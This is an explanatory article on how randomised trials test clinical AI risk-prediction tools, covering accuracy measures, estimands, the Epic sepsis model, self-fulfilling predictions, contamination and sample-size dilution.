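# Randomised trials of clinical AI risk-prediction tools

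## What a clinical prediction tool is and what a trial of one compares

A clinical prediction model estimates the probability that a person has a disease or will develop one. Statisticians traditionally built such models by regression on a few measurements. Newer ones use machine learning and can work from a mammogram, an electrocardiogram or the running record of a hospital stay. Hospitals and screening programmes use the estimates to decide who gets a scan, a referral or further examination. To find out whether patients benefit, investigators run randomised trials, in which they assign the intervention under study at random.

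An estimate can affect a patient only if it reaches someone who can act on it. A hospital therefore installs a *prediction tool*, which consists of the model, a score threshold above which clinicians should act, and a channel, such as an email or a line in the medical record, that carries the output to them. The *action* is whatever should follow, such as a scan or a bedside review. The tool and the action together make up the *package*, which is what most trials test.

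### From a heart tracing to an outcome

A 66-year-old woman might have an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, at a routine visit. She feels well but may have a low ejection fraction, meaning that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out too little of its blood with each beat. Treatment works best when it starts early. A heart ultrasound, or echocardiogram, would show whether her ejection fraction is low, but it is too expensive and slow to give to everyone who has an ECG.

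Carter, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Multisite, External Validation of an AI-Enabled ECG Algorithm*, tested software for choosing who should have one. Its only input is the digital ECG tracing. The software first rejects poor-quality recordings (2,040 of the 16,000 in their study), then uses a neural network to compute a score for each of the rest. It compares the score with a preset threshold and returns a positive or negative result. Clinicians do not see the score, because US device rules restrict this kind of software to a categorical answer. A patient who scores above the threshold is *flagged*.

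The algorithm's effect on care then depends on how people respond to its result. *Clinical trial design data for electrocardiogram artificial intelligence-guided screening* (Yao, McCoy and colleagues, 2019) describes the reports prepared for EAGLE, a primary-care trial of an earlier version of the algorithm. A negative report required nothing of the doctor, while a positive one suggested ordering an echocardiogram. Doctors received an email about each positive result, and reminders if they neither ordered the scan nor gave a reason. *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction* (Barry, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with clinicians after the trial. Some were glad of the prompt. Others had received flags for patients with known heart disease or end-stage liver failure, or had no time for an unplanned phone call.

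Suppose our patient's doctor does order the scan, and it shows a weak heart. She now has a diagnosis, which is an *intermediate outcome*: a result on the way to patient benefit. She still needs a prescription, has to take the drug, and has to respond to it before the tool can have spared her a hospital admission or lengthened her life. The whole chain is:

data → score → threshold → flag → clinician's decision → action → outcome

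Investigators can stop measuring at any point between a tool's prediction and the patient's health outcome. Two randomised trials of AI-read ECGs showed gains in diagnosis, but according to the review *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction*, neither had a design that could demonstrate benefits beyond diagnosis.

### How accurate the flags are

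Accuracy studies cover the first half of the chain, up to the flag. Carter and colleagues collected ECGs from four US sites, each paired with an echocardiogram taken within 30 days, and compared the software's answer with the ultrasound. They counted an ejection fraction of 40% or less as low, whereas the main trials use 50% or less. Scaled to 1,000 patients and rounded, their results come to this:

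| | Low ejection fraction | No low ejection fraction | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 67 | 151 | 218 |
| Not flagged | 12 | 770 | 782 |
| Total | 79 | 921 | 1,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of people with the condition whom the tool flags (67 of 79, or about 85%). *Specificity* is the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag (770 of 921, or about 84%). Both depend on knowing who has the heart condition, which the doctor does not know when the email arrives. The *positive predictive value* is the share of flagged patients who have the condition (67 of 218, or about 31%), so more than two in three flags are false alarms.

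The positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the condition is. If only 10 patients in 1,000 have a weak heart, a tool with the same sensitivity and specificity flags about 8 of them along with 162 healthy people, for a positive predictive value of 5%. The review *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application* reports a similar spread in prospective studies, with values of 4.9% to 6.9% for low ejection fraction in outpatients and 32.0% to 83.3% in groups where it is more common, though the models and thresholds also differed.

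Moving the threshold changes all of these numbers, but it doesn't change the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, usually shortened to *area under the curve* (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Carter and colleagues found an AUC of 0.92.

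The AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so it can be high even when the probabilities are wrong. *Calibration* is the agreement between predicted and observed risk. If a model assigns a 20% risk to 100 patients, about 20 of them should have the condition. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In 894 women its AUC was 0.91, but the number of cancers was 23% higher than the sum of its predicted probabilities. Such an error changes which patients exceed the threshold, but a doctor who sees only a flag cannot notice it.

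Choosing the threshold is a medical judgement about harms. For ADNEX a common choice is 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each one on a malignant tumour. Clinicians from different countries named thresholds from 5% to 40%. A measure called net benefit accounts for this trade-off by subtracting weighted false positives from true positives and dividing by the number of patients. Among 894 women, ADNEX flagged 414 with cancer and 164 without at the 10% threshold, so its net benefit was (414 − 164/9) / 894, or 0.44, which is better than operating extensively on everyone or on no one.

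Van Calster and colleagues consider it a mistake to conclude from a good AUC and good calibration that a model can guide decisions. They want a measure such as net benefit for that. But net benefit is still calculated from predictions and diagnoses, on the assumption that clinicians act at the threshold and that the action is worth what the weights imply.

### What random assignment adds

A hospital can't reliably check this by comparing flagged patients who had the scan with flagged patients who did not, because the two groups would have fared differently regardless of the scan. Doctors order scans for patients who already worry them and don't order them for patients who are too frail for treatment.

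Random assignment removes that link. According to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the commentary on the standard reporting guideline for trials, random assignment balances the known and unknown factors that affect prognosis and lets statisticians calculate how likely a difference would be to arise by chance alone. The people who enrol participants must not know the next assignment in advance, because that knowledge could affect who enters each group. The *unit of randomisation*, meaning whatever is assigned at random, may be a patient, a clinician, a ward, a clinic or a hospital.

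To keep the groups balanced, investigators use *intention-to-treat* analysis, which counts everyone in the group to which they were randomly assigned. In a trial of a prediction tool, patients assigned to the tool group stay in it even if their doctor deleted every alert. The result is therefore the effect of offering the tool, whether or not doctors use it, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes. The guidelines also suggest reporting the effect among those who used the system. In the simplest case, analysts divide the intention-to-treat effect by the difference in use between the groups. This is valid only if assignment affects outcomes solely through use of the tool.

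A trial can only estimate an effect, and a *confidence interval* gives the range of effects compatible with the data. At the usual 95% level, the interval should contain the true effect in about 95 of 100 similar studies. Suppose 10.0% of patients die under usual care and 10.2% with the tool, and the interval for the difference runs from 0.6 percentage points fewer deaths with the tool to 1.0 points more. How to interpret this result depends on what the investigators set out to show.

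Most trials are *superiority* trials, which are designed to provide evidence against the assumption that the two options do equally well. The imaginary trial did not provide it, because its interval includes zero, but it also did not show that the tool makes no difference.

A *non-inferiority* trial suits a tool with some other advantage, such as fewer scans or less work for radiologists, as long as patients do not fare noticeably worse. The investigators set a *non-inferiority margin*, the largest worsening they would accept. The imaginary tool passes with a margin of 1.5 points, because the whole interval lies on the acceptable side, but fails with a margin of 0.8. Since the same data can support either verdict, *Reporting of Noninferiority Margins on ClinicalTrials.gov*, a systematic review of trial registrations, says investigators must justify the margin and set it when planning the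 trial.

### Three effects a trial can measure

A trial needs a precisely defined *estimand*, the exact effect that investigators want to measure, because "Does the tool work?" is too vague to answer. The CONSORT commentary breaks the estimand into the population, the treatments being compared, the outcome, the summary measure (such as a risk ratio) and the handling of later events that complicate the comparison. One such event is a doctor ignoring the tool's flag, and investigators usually count the patient's outcome regardless. Writing down the estimand beforehand stops researchers from switching to a different effect once they have seen the data.

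Three estimands matter most for prediction tools. Let X be a patient's data, and let f(X) be 1 if the model flags the patient and 0 otherwise. Y is the outcome, here 1 for a correct diagnosis of low ejection fraction and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over patients.

A hospital deciding whether to switch a tool on needs to know whether giving it to clinicians helps everyone scored:

E[Y(tool)] − E[Y(no tool)]

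Chen and Oberst (2025), in *Just Trial Once*, treat the control group in such a trial as a model that never raises an alert. They assume that the outcome depends on the model's performance as well as on the patient and the alert, because clinicians respond differently to a system they have learned to distrust. The effect measured by the trial includes these responses, but the trial alone cannot show why a result is disappointing. The test may be too inaccurate, clinicians may use its results badly, or the treatment that follows may not work, as Hot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2021) point out for diagnostic tests generally in *Randomized test-treatment studies with an outlook on adaptive designs*.

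One can ask instead whether the action helps the people flagged:

E[Y(action) − Y(usual care) | f(X) = 1]

The bar means "among those for whom". This design enrols only flagged patients, then randomly assigns who gets the action. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes it in similar notation. ScreenTrustMRI, a breast-screening trial of extra MRI scans, uses this design. Such a trial leaves out unflagged patients, including anyone the model missed.

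Finally, a hospital that already selects patients somehow, by age, by clinical judgement or with an older model, will want to know whether the new model chooses better. With g(X) for the existing rule, the estimand is:

E[Y(f(X))] − E[Y(g(X))]

This notation assumes that the action always follows the flag, which Nercessian and colleagues adopt as an explicit condition.

Trials of the same model in the same patients can give very different results, as the 1,000 patients in the table show. Suppose doctors already order an echocardiogram for 30% of the patients the model would flag, whether or not they have a weak heart, and for 60% once they see the flags. Care of unflagged patients stays the same, and echocardiograms are always accurate. Usual care then finds 20 of the 67 weak hearts in the flagged group, and the tool raises that to 40. Across everyone scored, the gain is 20 in 1,000, or 2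 percentage points. If investigators instead randomise only flagged patients and make sure that everyone in the action group gets an echocardiogram, the diagnosis rate is 67 in 218 with the action and 20 in 218 without. That is a gain of 22 percentage points, about eleven times the first figure.

Part of the gap is dilution, since most people scored are never flagged. The rest comes from doctors who see a flag and do not act. The EAGLE trial shows the dilution. Its algorithm scored patients in both groups but sent results only to clinicians in the intervention group, a practice known as *silent scoring*, so the investigators could identify the control patients it would have flagged. According to the trial report, *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (2021), among the 6% of patients with a positive result, 14.5% of the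 control group and 19.5% of the intervention group received a new diagnosis. Among all patients, the figures were 1.6% and 2.1%.

Comparing two selection rules can give a different result again. Suppose an older rule also flags 218 of the 1,000 patients but catches only 55 of the weak hearts, and only flagged patients get a scan. Switching to the new model finds 12 more cases, a gain of 1.2 points. All of the gain comes from patients on whom the rules disagree, because the others get the same care either way. If the rules disagree on 80 patients, the gain among them is 12/80, or 15 points. Hot and colleagues give the general formula, which divides the overall difference by the share of patients with conflicting results. Some trials therefore give everyone both tests and measure the difference among patients whose results conflict. In one example in *Comparing diagnostic tests and biomarkers*,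 this design was nearly four times as efficient as a conventional trial in terms of people recruited.

If the older rule had caught the same 67 patients with weak hearts, the new model would have added nothing, but a trial of scanning the patients the model flagged would still have shown a gain of 22 points. If an action helped everyone equally, investigators could even flag patients at random, randomise those patients to receive it or not, and find a clear benefit.

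## Why an accurate model may not help patients

An accurate model helps patients only if clinicians learn something new from its flags and act differently because of them, and the action works for the people flagged. For example, a tool might correctly flag 80 of 100 hospital patients who will deteriorate. If clinicians were already treating 60 of those 80, they learn something new about only 20. If they act on half of those 20 flags, and the treatment prevents deterioration in one patient in five, the tool helps two patients. Raising the model's sensitivity from 80% to 90%, with the other proportions unchanged, would increase that to 2.25. Keeping sensitivity at 80% but using a treatment that works twice as often would increase it to four.

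An accuracy study measures how well a model predicts risk, not what happens to patients afterwards. Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues (2025) write in *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact* that health systems nevertheless adopt most risk models based on predictive accuracy alone, and that only a small fraction of publications on such models evaluate their effect on patients.

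### What clinicians already know

A model can score well on accuracy by detecting what clinicians have already noticed. The best-known example is a model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs and needs prompt antibiotics. Epic Systems, a US medical-record software company, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. It recalculates each patient's sepsis risk every 15 minutes.

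Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation of Epic's sepsis model in 2021, meaning a test on patients whose data were not used to build it. The study covered 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019, of which 7% involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the threshold they studied, the model flagged 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight of them to find one case.

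In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh attributes the gap between the tool's claimed and measured accuracy to how Epic defined sepsis. The developers relied on billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the onset of sepsis from when a clinician intervened. The model was therefore trained to detect sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it. The Michigan team discarded scores from after that point.

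The model flagged 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, but only 183 of those 843 patients had gone without timely antibiotics. Even if staff had acted on every flag, the model could have led to earlier treatment in only one of every 38 stays it flagged, including stays without sepsis.

Some of the inputs to Epic's sepsis model probably reflect a clinician's suspicion, according to University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), since patients don't get blood cultures or antibiotics until they have symptoms. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds* quotes researchers who found that the predictions came long after clinicians had recognised possible sepsis and acted on it. Epic replied that its model was the most accurate of the scoring systems in that study. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction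 Model of Sepsis* cites validations at different hospitals with AUCs ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

These figures describe the first version. Epic released a second in 2022, which hospitals tune on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations still had the original. The study tested both versions on 227,091 patient encounters in four US health systems. Across these systems, the AUC was 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. The new version kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians acted on a suspicion of sepsis by ordering antibiotics, a body-fluid culture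 or a lactate test. Its correct flags came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first such order.

So the second version can give clinicians new information, but it is less clear whether they can use it. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Counting every alert, staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 to catch one case that began within the next 12 hours. Wong and colleagues did not study deaths. Some hospitals have compared death rates before and after launching a sepsis tool, but this mixes the tool's effect with the effects of everything else that changed.

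The researchers also point out a weakness in their accuracy figures. A patient counted as a sepsis case only if clinicians had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. If an alert prompted a doctor to do both, the patient could be counted as a case and the alert as correct. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the launch, which suggests that this distortion was small.

In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem by running the second version silently on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group. The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. When they excluded predictions made after doctors first ordered a lactate test, the AUC for the definition they had trained the model on fell from 0.89 to 0.75.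 Excluding predictions made after the first order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics caused no such fall. Some of the second version's accuracy therefore still seems to come from patients doctors were already worried about.

### High risk is not high benefit

Even if the flag tells clinicians something they didn't know and they act on it every time, the result depends on which patients the action helps. Take two hypothetical groups of 1,000 patients. In group A, the action lowers the risk of a bad event from 20% to 19%. In group B, it lowers the risk from 8% to 4%.

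| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Events without the action | 200 | 80 |
| Events with the action | 190 | 40 |
| Events prevented | 10 | 40 |
| Patients treated per event prevented | 100 | 25 |

An accurate model with a threshold of 10% flags everyone in group A and no one in group B, so the hospital treats group A and prevents 10 events. If it instead chose 1,000 of the 2,000 patients by lottery, it would treat about 500 from each group and prevent 25 events.

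Choosing patients by risk works well when the action cuts everyone's risk by the same proportion. A drug that removed a quarter of the risk would lower it by five percentage points in group A but only two in group B. The approach fails when the patients at highest risk are ill for reasons that the action can't affect. A more accurate model may then do more harm than a cruder one, if it is more accurate because it finds more of these patients. Chen and Oberst simulate a case in which outcomes get worse as accuracy improves.

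Something like this may have happened at Kaiser Permanente Northern California, which runs 21 hospitals. On the morning patients are due to go home, its Transitions Program uses a model to estimate their risk of death or readmission within 30 days. Those with a risk of 25% or higher get a bedside visit from a case manager, regular phone calls and an early appointment with their own doctor. An initial analysis linked the programme to about 1,200 fewer readmissions and 300 fewer deaths a year, but the effect looked somewhat weaker in the patients at highest risk.

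In *A Causal Machine Learning Framework for Predicting Preventable Hospital Readmissions*, Marafino, Schuler and colleagues (2020) studied a Kaiser programme to prevent readmissions. They used a *causal forest*, a machine-learning method that estimates how much a treatment changes a patient's risk, rather than the risk itself. From about 1.5 million hospital stays, they calculated that offering the programme to the patients expected to benefit most could prevent nearly four times as many readmissions as offering it to those at highest risk. Kaiser did not assign the programme at random, however, so the estimate depends on the assumption that hospital records capture every relevant difference between patients who got it and those who didn't.

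*A probabilistic approach to enhance the efficiency of case finding* divided readmitted patients into thirds by predicted risk. The odds that a readmission was potentially preventable were 6.6 times as high in the lowest third as in the highest. But these odds cover only patients who were readmitted. The average predicted risk was 3.2% in the lowest third and 18.7% in the highest, so a low-risk patient was about one-sixth as likely to be readmitted at all. Per patient discharged, the difference in preventable readmissions mostly disappears and may even reverse.

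Randomised data allow more reliable estimates of benefit. *The High-benefit Approach* (Inoue, 2025) describes a reanalysis of SPRINT, a large trial of intensive blood-pressure treatment. Among people with a systolic pressure of 130 or more, the usual high-risk group, intensive treatment lowered cardiovascular risk by an estimated 1.65 percentage points. Among people who a causal forest predicted would benefit, the estimated reduction was 9.36 points. Both estimates come from modelling one trial's data afterwards, and SPRINT did not select patients by predicted benefit, so such a large difference needs testing in a new trial.

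Low scores can also mislead. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) explains that most models estimate risk under the care that patients in the training data received. In one project, researchers hoped to find pneumonia patients whose risk of death was low enough for treatment at home. Their model rated patients with asthma as low risk because those patients had done well under intensive hospital treatment, which they would have lost if sent home. QRISK3, which British family doctors use when deciding whether to offer statins, has a milder form of the same problem. Its developers ignored statins that people started during follow-up, so someone may appear to be at low risk because similar people went on to take the drug.

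A model that includes treatment as an input can still mislead doctors about the effect of that treatment. PREDICT, a New Zealand model, gives one example patient a five-year cardiovascular risk of 11% if she takes blood-pressure medication and 8% if she does not. Stopping the medication would not lower her risk. The prediction is higher with medication because doctors prescribe it to people with a history of high blood pressure, which raises risk by itself and is not included in the model. Van Geloven and colleagues want developers to predict what a patient's risk would be under each treatment option. That requires either data from randomised trials or assumptions about why some patients got the treatment and others did not.

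### Predictions that come true because of the treatment decision

Doctors sometimes use a poor prognosis as a reason to treat less. Prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer, for example, are meant to spare patients a harsh treatment that probably won't help them. If the treatment would have helped, the patient does badly without it, and the prediction looks correct.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, work through a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give less palliative radiotherapy, because of its side effects. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing. It then reserves radiotherapy for patients with slow-growing tumours, who live longer on average. Fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, though, so the centre now withholds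 it from the patients who had the most to gain.

Suppose, for illustration, that there are 100 patients with each kind of tumour. Of those with slow-growing tumours, 60 survive for six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive with it and 20 without it. If everyone gets radiotherapy, the model's AUC is 0.60. If the centre follows the model and withholds radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumours, 20 more of them die within six months. The AUC then rises to 0.71 because the gap in survival between the two groups has widened.

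A calibration check would catch this one, because the model predicted 40% survival for the fast-growing tumours and only 20% of those patients survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts to use it for treatment decisions, then either nobody's treatment changed or it changed only for patients on whom the treatment has no effect. A useful model should therefore lose its calibration, but so will a harmful one, and so will a model in a hospital that starts to admit sicker patients.

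The AUC is no easier to interpret. Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out what a change in AUC means in a simplified setting, where the model uses a single yes-or-no feature and the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one:

| Who gets treated under the model | Before the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at high risk of a bad event | No one treated | Harm | Benefit |
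| Patients at high risk of a bad event | Everyone treated | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good outlook | No one treated | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good outlook | Everyone treated | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy example belongs in the bottom row. Real hospitals treat some patients and not others, so nobody can determine a tool's effect from this table. The table does show that AUC can rise with either result. In the researchers' simulations, the AUC of harmful models stayed the same or rose even when the treatment effects were ordinary in size.

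An accurate model will predict worse outcomes for groups that have received poor care in the past. If clinicians take these predictions to mean that treatment is futile, those groups will continue to receive poor care. Decisions about palliative care, the example in *Actions Have Consequences* (2026), are even harder to check. The right patients for it are those who would die even with curative treatment, but once a patient has moved to palliative care and died, no one can observe whether she would have survived with curative treatment.

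### Success that looks like failure

When clinicians respond to a high score by preventing the event, the tool can appear less accurate. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 patients and flags 100, of whom 30 would have the event under usual care. Another 18 events occur among the 900 unflagged patients, so the tool flags 30 of 48 events (63%). If clinicians act on every flag and halve the risk, only 15 flagged patients have the event, and the tool appears to catch 15 of 33 events (45%).

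| | No one acts on the flags | Clinicians act on every flag |
|---|---:|---:|
| Events among the 100 flagged patients | 30 | 15 |
| Events among the 900 unflagged patients | 18 | 18 |
| Positive predictive value | 30% | 15% |
| Sensitivity | 63% | 45% |

The 15 people the tool saved now count as false alarms. A hospital committee that saw only the right-hand column might well switch the tool off. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that low AUCs after deployment, such as the one in the 2021 Epic validation, could arise this way. Singh's explanation fits the Epic validation better, since the Michigan team got the low figure after excluding scores generated after clinicians had intervened.

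Retraining the model on the new data makes matters worse. The updated model estimates these patients' risk at 15%, because the new data only show what happens to such patients when clinicians act. If the hospital's threshold is 20%, the new version stops flagging them, clinicians stop acting, and the risk returns to 30%. The next update, trained on those outcomes, will flag them again. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of such feedback, lists both the underestimated risk and the swings between versions among the known hazards of retraining.

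Measuring accuracy only in untreated patients fails as a remedy once clinicians trust a model, because the untreated patients are then mostly those with low scores, and few high-risk patients are left on whom to test it. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) explains this problem. It also uses simulations to examine how too much trust in a model can delay the discovery that it has deteriorated. Statisticians can correct for treatment with causal methods, but the corrections depend on knowing why clinicians treated the patients they did. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) describes the use of these methods for a readmission model whose high scores lead to follow-up appointments.

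A randomised trial can show how often flagged patients would have the event without the tool, if the model also scores control patients and clinicians don't see those scores. Among control patients who would have been flagged, 30% have the event, compared with 15% of flagged patients in the tool group. The tool has therefore halved their risk, although the 15% rate alone made the model look inaccurate.

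### When accuracy evidence can be enough

A new test does not always need its own trial, because other evidence is sometimes enough. *Using patient management as a surrogate for patient health outcomes* splits the claim that a test improves health into two assumptions and asks for evidence on each. If the claim is that a new test finds more cases, a study comparing it with the existing test can support the first assumption. The second assumption is that treating the additional patients does them more good than harm. Supporting it requires, among other things, evidence that these patients face a serious risk if untreated.

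The simplest case is a tool that finds the same patients as the current test but raises fewer false alarms. If trials have already shown that treatment helps those patients, and doctors respond to the new result as they did to the old one, repeating the treatment trials would add little. The benefit is fewer unnecessary scans, which researchers can count in an accuracy study.

The extra cases found by a more sensitive tool, however, may be milder. Staub, Lord and colleagues, in *Judging when improved test accuracy will lead to improved treatment outcomes*, give the example of blood clots in the lung, where CT angiography picks up a milder range of disease than the older ventilation–perfusion scan. Someone with a small clot may benefit less from blood thinners but face the same risk of bleeding. The same question arises for the 66-year-old woman whose ECG suggested a weak heart. If the drug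 trials recruited people who had gone to their doctors out of breath, the results may not apply to someone who feels well and whose condition was detected only by software.

Many hospital prediction tools fail to help patients because no proven treatment follows the warning. A warning that a patient may deteriorate usually calls for a bedside review, which can range from a glance at the chart to a transfer to intensive care. Earlier treatment trials cannot show how such a varied response affects the patients flagged.

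## Why a prediction tool is harder to trial than a drug

To learn how a prediction tool and the clinical response to it affect patients, investigators have to randomise the two together, which is harder than randomising a drug. In a typical drug trial, everyone enrolled has the condition the drug is meant to treat. Some take the drug and others an identical-looking placebo, the drug acts on the person who takes it, and the last patient gets the same molecule as the first. Many drug trials fall short of this because patients skip doses or no convincing placebo exists, but a trial of a prediction tool can fall short on all of these points at once.

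### The tool acts on the clinician

A prediction tool gives information to clinicians, but investigators measure the health of the clinicians' patients. A clinician who stops reading the alerts takes the tool away from all their patients, while a patient who stops taking a trial drug affects only their own result.

Clinicians may also respond differently to their first alert and their hundredth. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, split the effect at any point in a trial into two parts:

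total effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

The immediate effect is what happens when a clinician gets the tool for the first time at that point. The habituation effect is the further difference made by having used it all along. If the first is positive and the second negative, the tool helped until clinicians began either to ignore it or to follow it uncritically. Researchers can't tell which happened from the numbers alone, so Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviewing the clinicians as well. They also define a skilling effect, which compares clinicians who have just lost the tool with clinicians who never had it. A negative value means that using the tool made clinicians worse at deciding without it.

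Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials of algorithm-assisted decisions published from January 2023 to June 2026, of which 149 were in medicine. In every trial some participants used the algorithm more than once, but only 51 trials (19%) examined whether its effect changed with repeated use or persisted after the algorithm was removed. Three-quarters of the trials took place in laboratories or used written cases, where fatigue has little time to develop.

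### Clinicians know who has the tool

In a drug trial, a placebo keeps patients' and doctors' expectations from affecting the result. Clinicians have to see a prediction tool's alert to act on it, so the nearest thing to a placebo would be an alert shown at random. Chen and Oberst explain that trials don't usually randomise the predictions themselves because random alerts would undermine trust in the tool. Trust affects how clinicians respond to alerts, so random alerts would change the effect under study.

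Two trials of pop-up alerts for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, show how loosely researchers use the word "blinded". A fixed rule based on a blood test, rather than an AI model, triggered these alerts, but the difficulties are the same. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) describes its trial as double-blinded. The investigators did not know which patients were in which group until enrolment ended, but the treating clinicians saw the pop-ups. *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial of a similar pop-up that prompted doctors to stop certain drugs, and describes that trial as open-label.

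Investigators can still blind people other than the clinicians. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a trial of a text-generating assistant, the clinicians knew the group assignment, but the patients and the staff who interviewed them afterwards did not. A doctor who has seen a flag from the tool looks harder for disease, so a rise in diagnoses is partly due to the extra searching. Deaths are recorded however hard the doctor looks, but they are rarer than diagnoses, so a trial that measures them must be larger.

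### Clinicians apply the lesson to control patients

A heart drug affects only the patient who takes it, but a clinician who learns from an alert may also treat her next control patient better. This is a form of *contamination*, in which control patients receive some of the intervention, and it makes the two groups more alike.

One remedy is to randomise clinicians instead of patients, as the trial of the text-generating assistant did. Its users worked alone in consultation rooms. This is difficult on hospital wards, where many people look after each patient. In the 2021 kidney trial, the alerts for a typical patient reached seven clinicians. Wilson and colleagues therefore randomised patients and enlarged the sample by 20%, to 6,030, to allow for clinicians learning from the alerts.

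The sample a trial needs grows with the inverse square of the effect, so 20% more participants make up for losing about 9% of the effect. *A scoping review of the problems and solutions associated with contamination* found that in mental health trials about one in eight control participants typically received the active treatment. If that removed an eighth of the effect, a trial would need 31% more people. Randomising groups of patients also requires a larger sample, because patients of the same doctors tend to have similar results. A meta-analysis, *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*, counts the 22,641 patients in the cluster-randomised EAGLE trial as equivalent to 12,216 independent ones. On those figures, clustering would need fewer patients only if contamination removed more than about a quarter of the effect.

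Hemming and Taljaard (2023), in *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial*, likewise say that a trial often needs far fewer extra patients to allow for contamination than to allow for clustering. They add that contamination predictably biases a trial towards no effect. However, if staff recruit patients after learning which group their clinic is in, the two groups may differ from the start, biasing the result in an unpredictable direction.

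Enrolling more patients restores a trial's chance of detecting an effect despite contamination, but the estimate of that effect remains too small. Analysts can correct the estimate if they know how much contamination occurred, but this is hard to measure when it comes from what doctors remember. In the 2023 kidney trial, Wilson and colleagues looked for indirect signs of contamination and found that the alerts worked no less well in hospitals that had used them longer, or among clinicians who had already seen many. These results are reassuring, but neither test would detect contamination from what clinicians learned in their first few alerts.

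Randomising patients can also bias the result even when clinicians don't apply what they learn from the tool to control patients. Each clinician sees the tool for only half her patients, so she gets less used to it than she would after a full launch. Wang and Baiocchi derive the size of this bias in a simple model of yes-or-no decisions. Suppose the tool is right 80% of the time, and constant use would eventually make clinicians 20 percentage points more likely to follow it. When a clinician switches to the tool's answer, she is right 80% of the time instead of 20%. Habit therefore raises accuracy by 0.20 × 0.60, or 12 percentage points. In a long trial that shows the tool for half the patients, the habit is only half as strong, so investigators measure 6 of those 12 points. If clinicians instead grow tired of false alarms, the trial makes the tool look better than it will be after launch,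 because they see only half as many.

To avoid this, Wang and Baiocchi propose giving some clinicians the tool throughout, giving others none, and having the rest gain or lose it at randomly assigned times. In their simulations of growing reliance, when habit was strong, this design needed about 175 clinicians or more to give a more accurate overall estimate than randomising patients. When habit was weak, it needed about 3,700. The median trial in their review had 89 decision-makers.

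### Most people scored are never flagged

In a drug trial, the entry criteria restrict enrolment to people who might benefit from the drug. A prediction tool is itself meant to pick out the people who might benefit from a change in care. If investigators randomise everyone it scores, most participants get the same care in both groups, because the tool flags only a minority of them.

Suppose a tool flags 6% of patients, as EAGLE's did. Among flagged patients, 10% have a bad event under usual care, and the action lowers that to 8%. The remaining 94% have a 1% risk in either group. The overall event rates are:

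usual care: 0.06 × 10% + 0.94 × 1% = 1.54%

tool: 0.06 × 8% + 0.94 × 1% = 1.42%

A benefit of 2 percentage points for the flagged patients has become a difference of 0.12 points between the groups. For a yes-or-no outcome and two groups of equal size, the standard formula for the number of people per group is:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₀ − p₁)²

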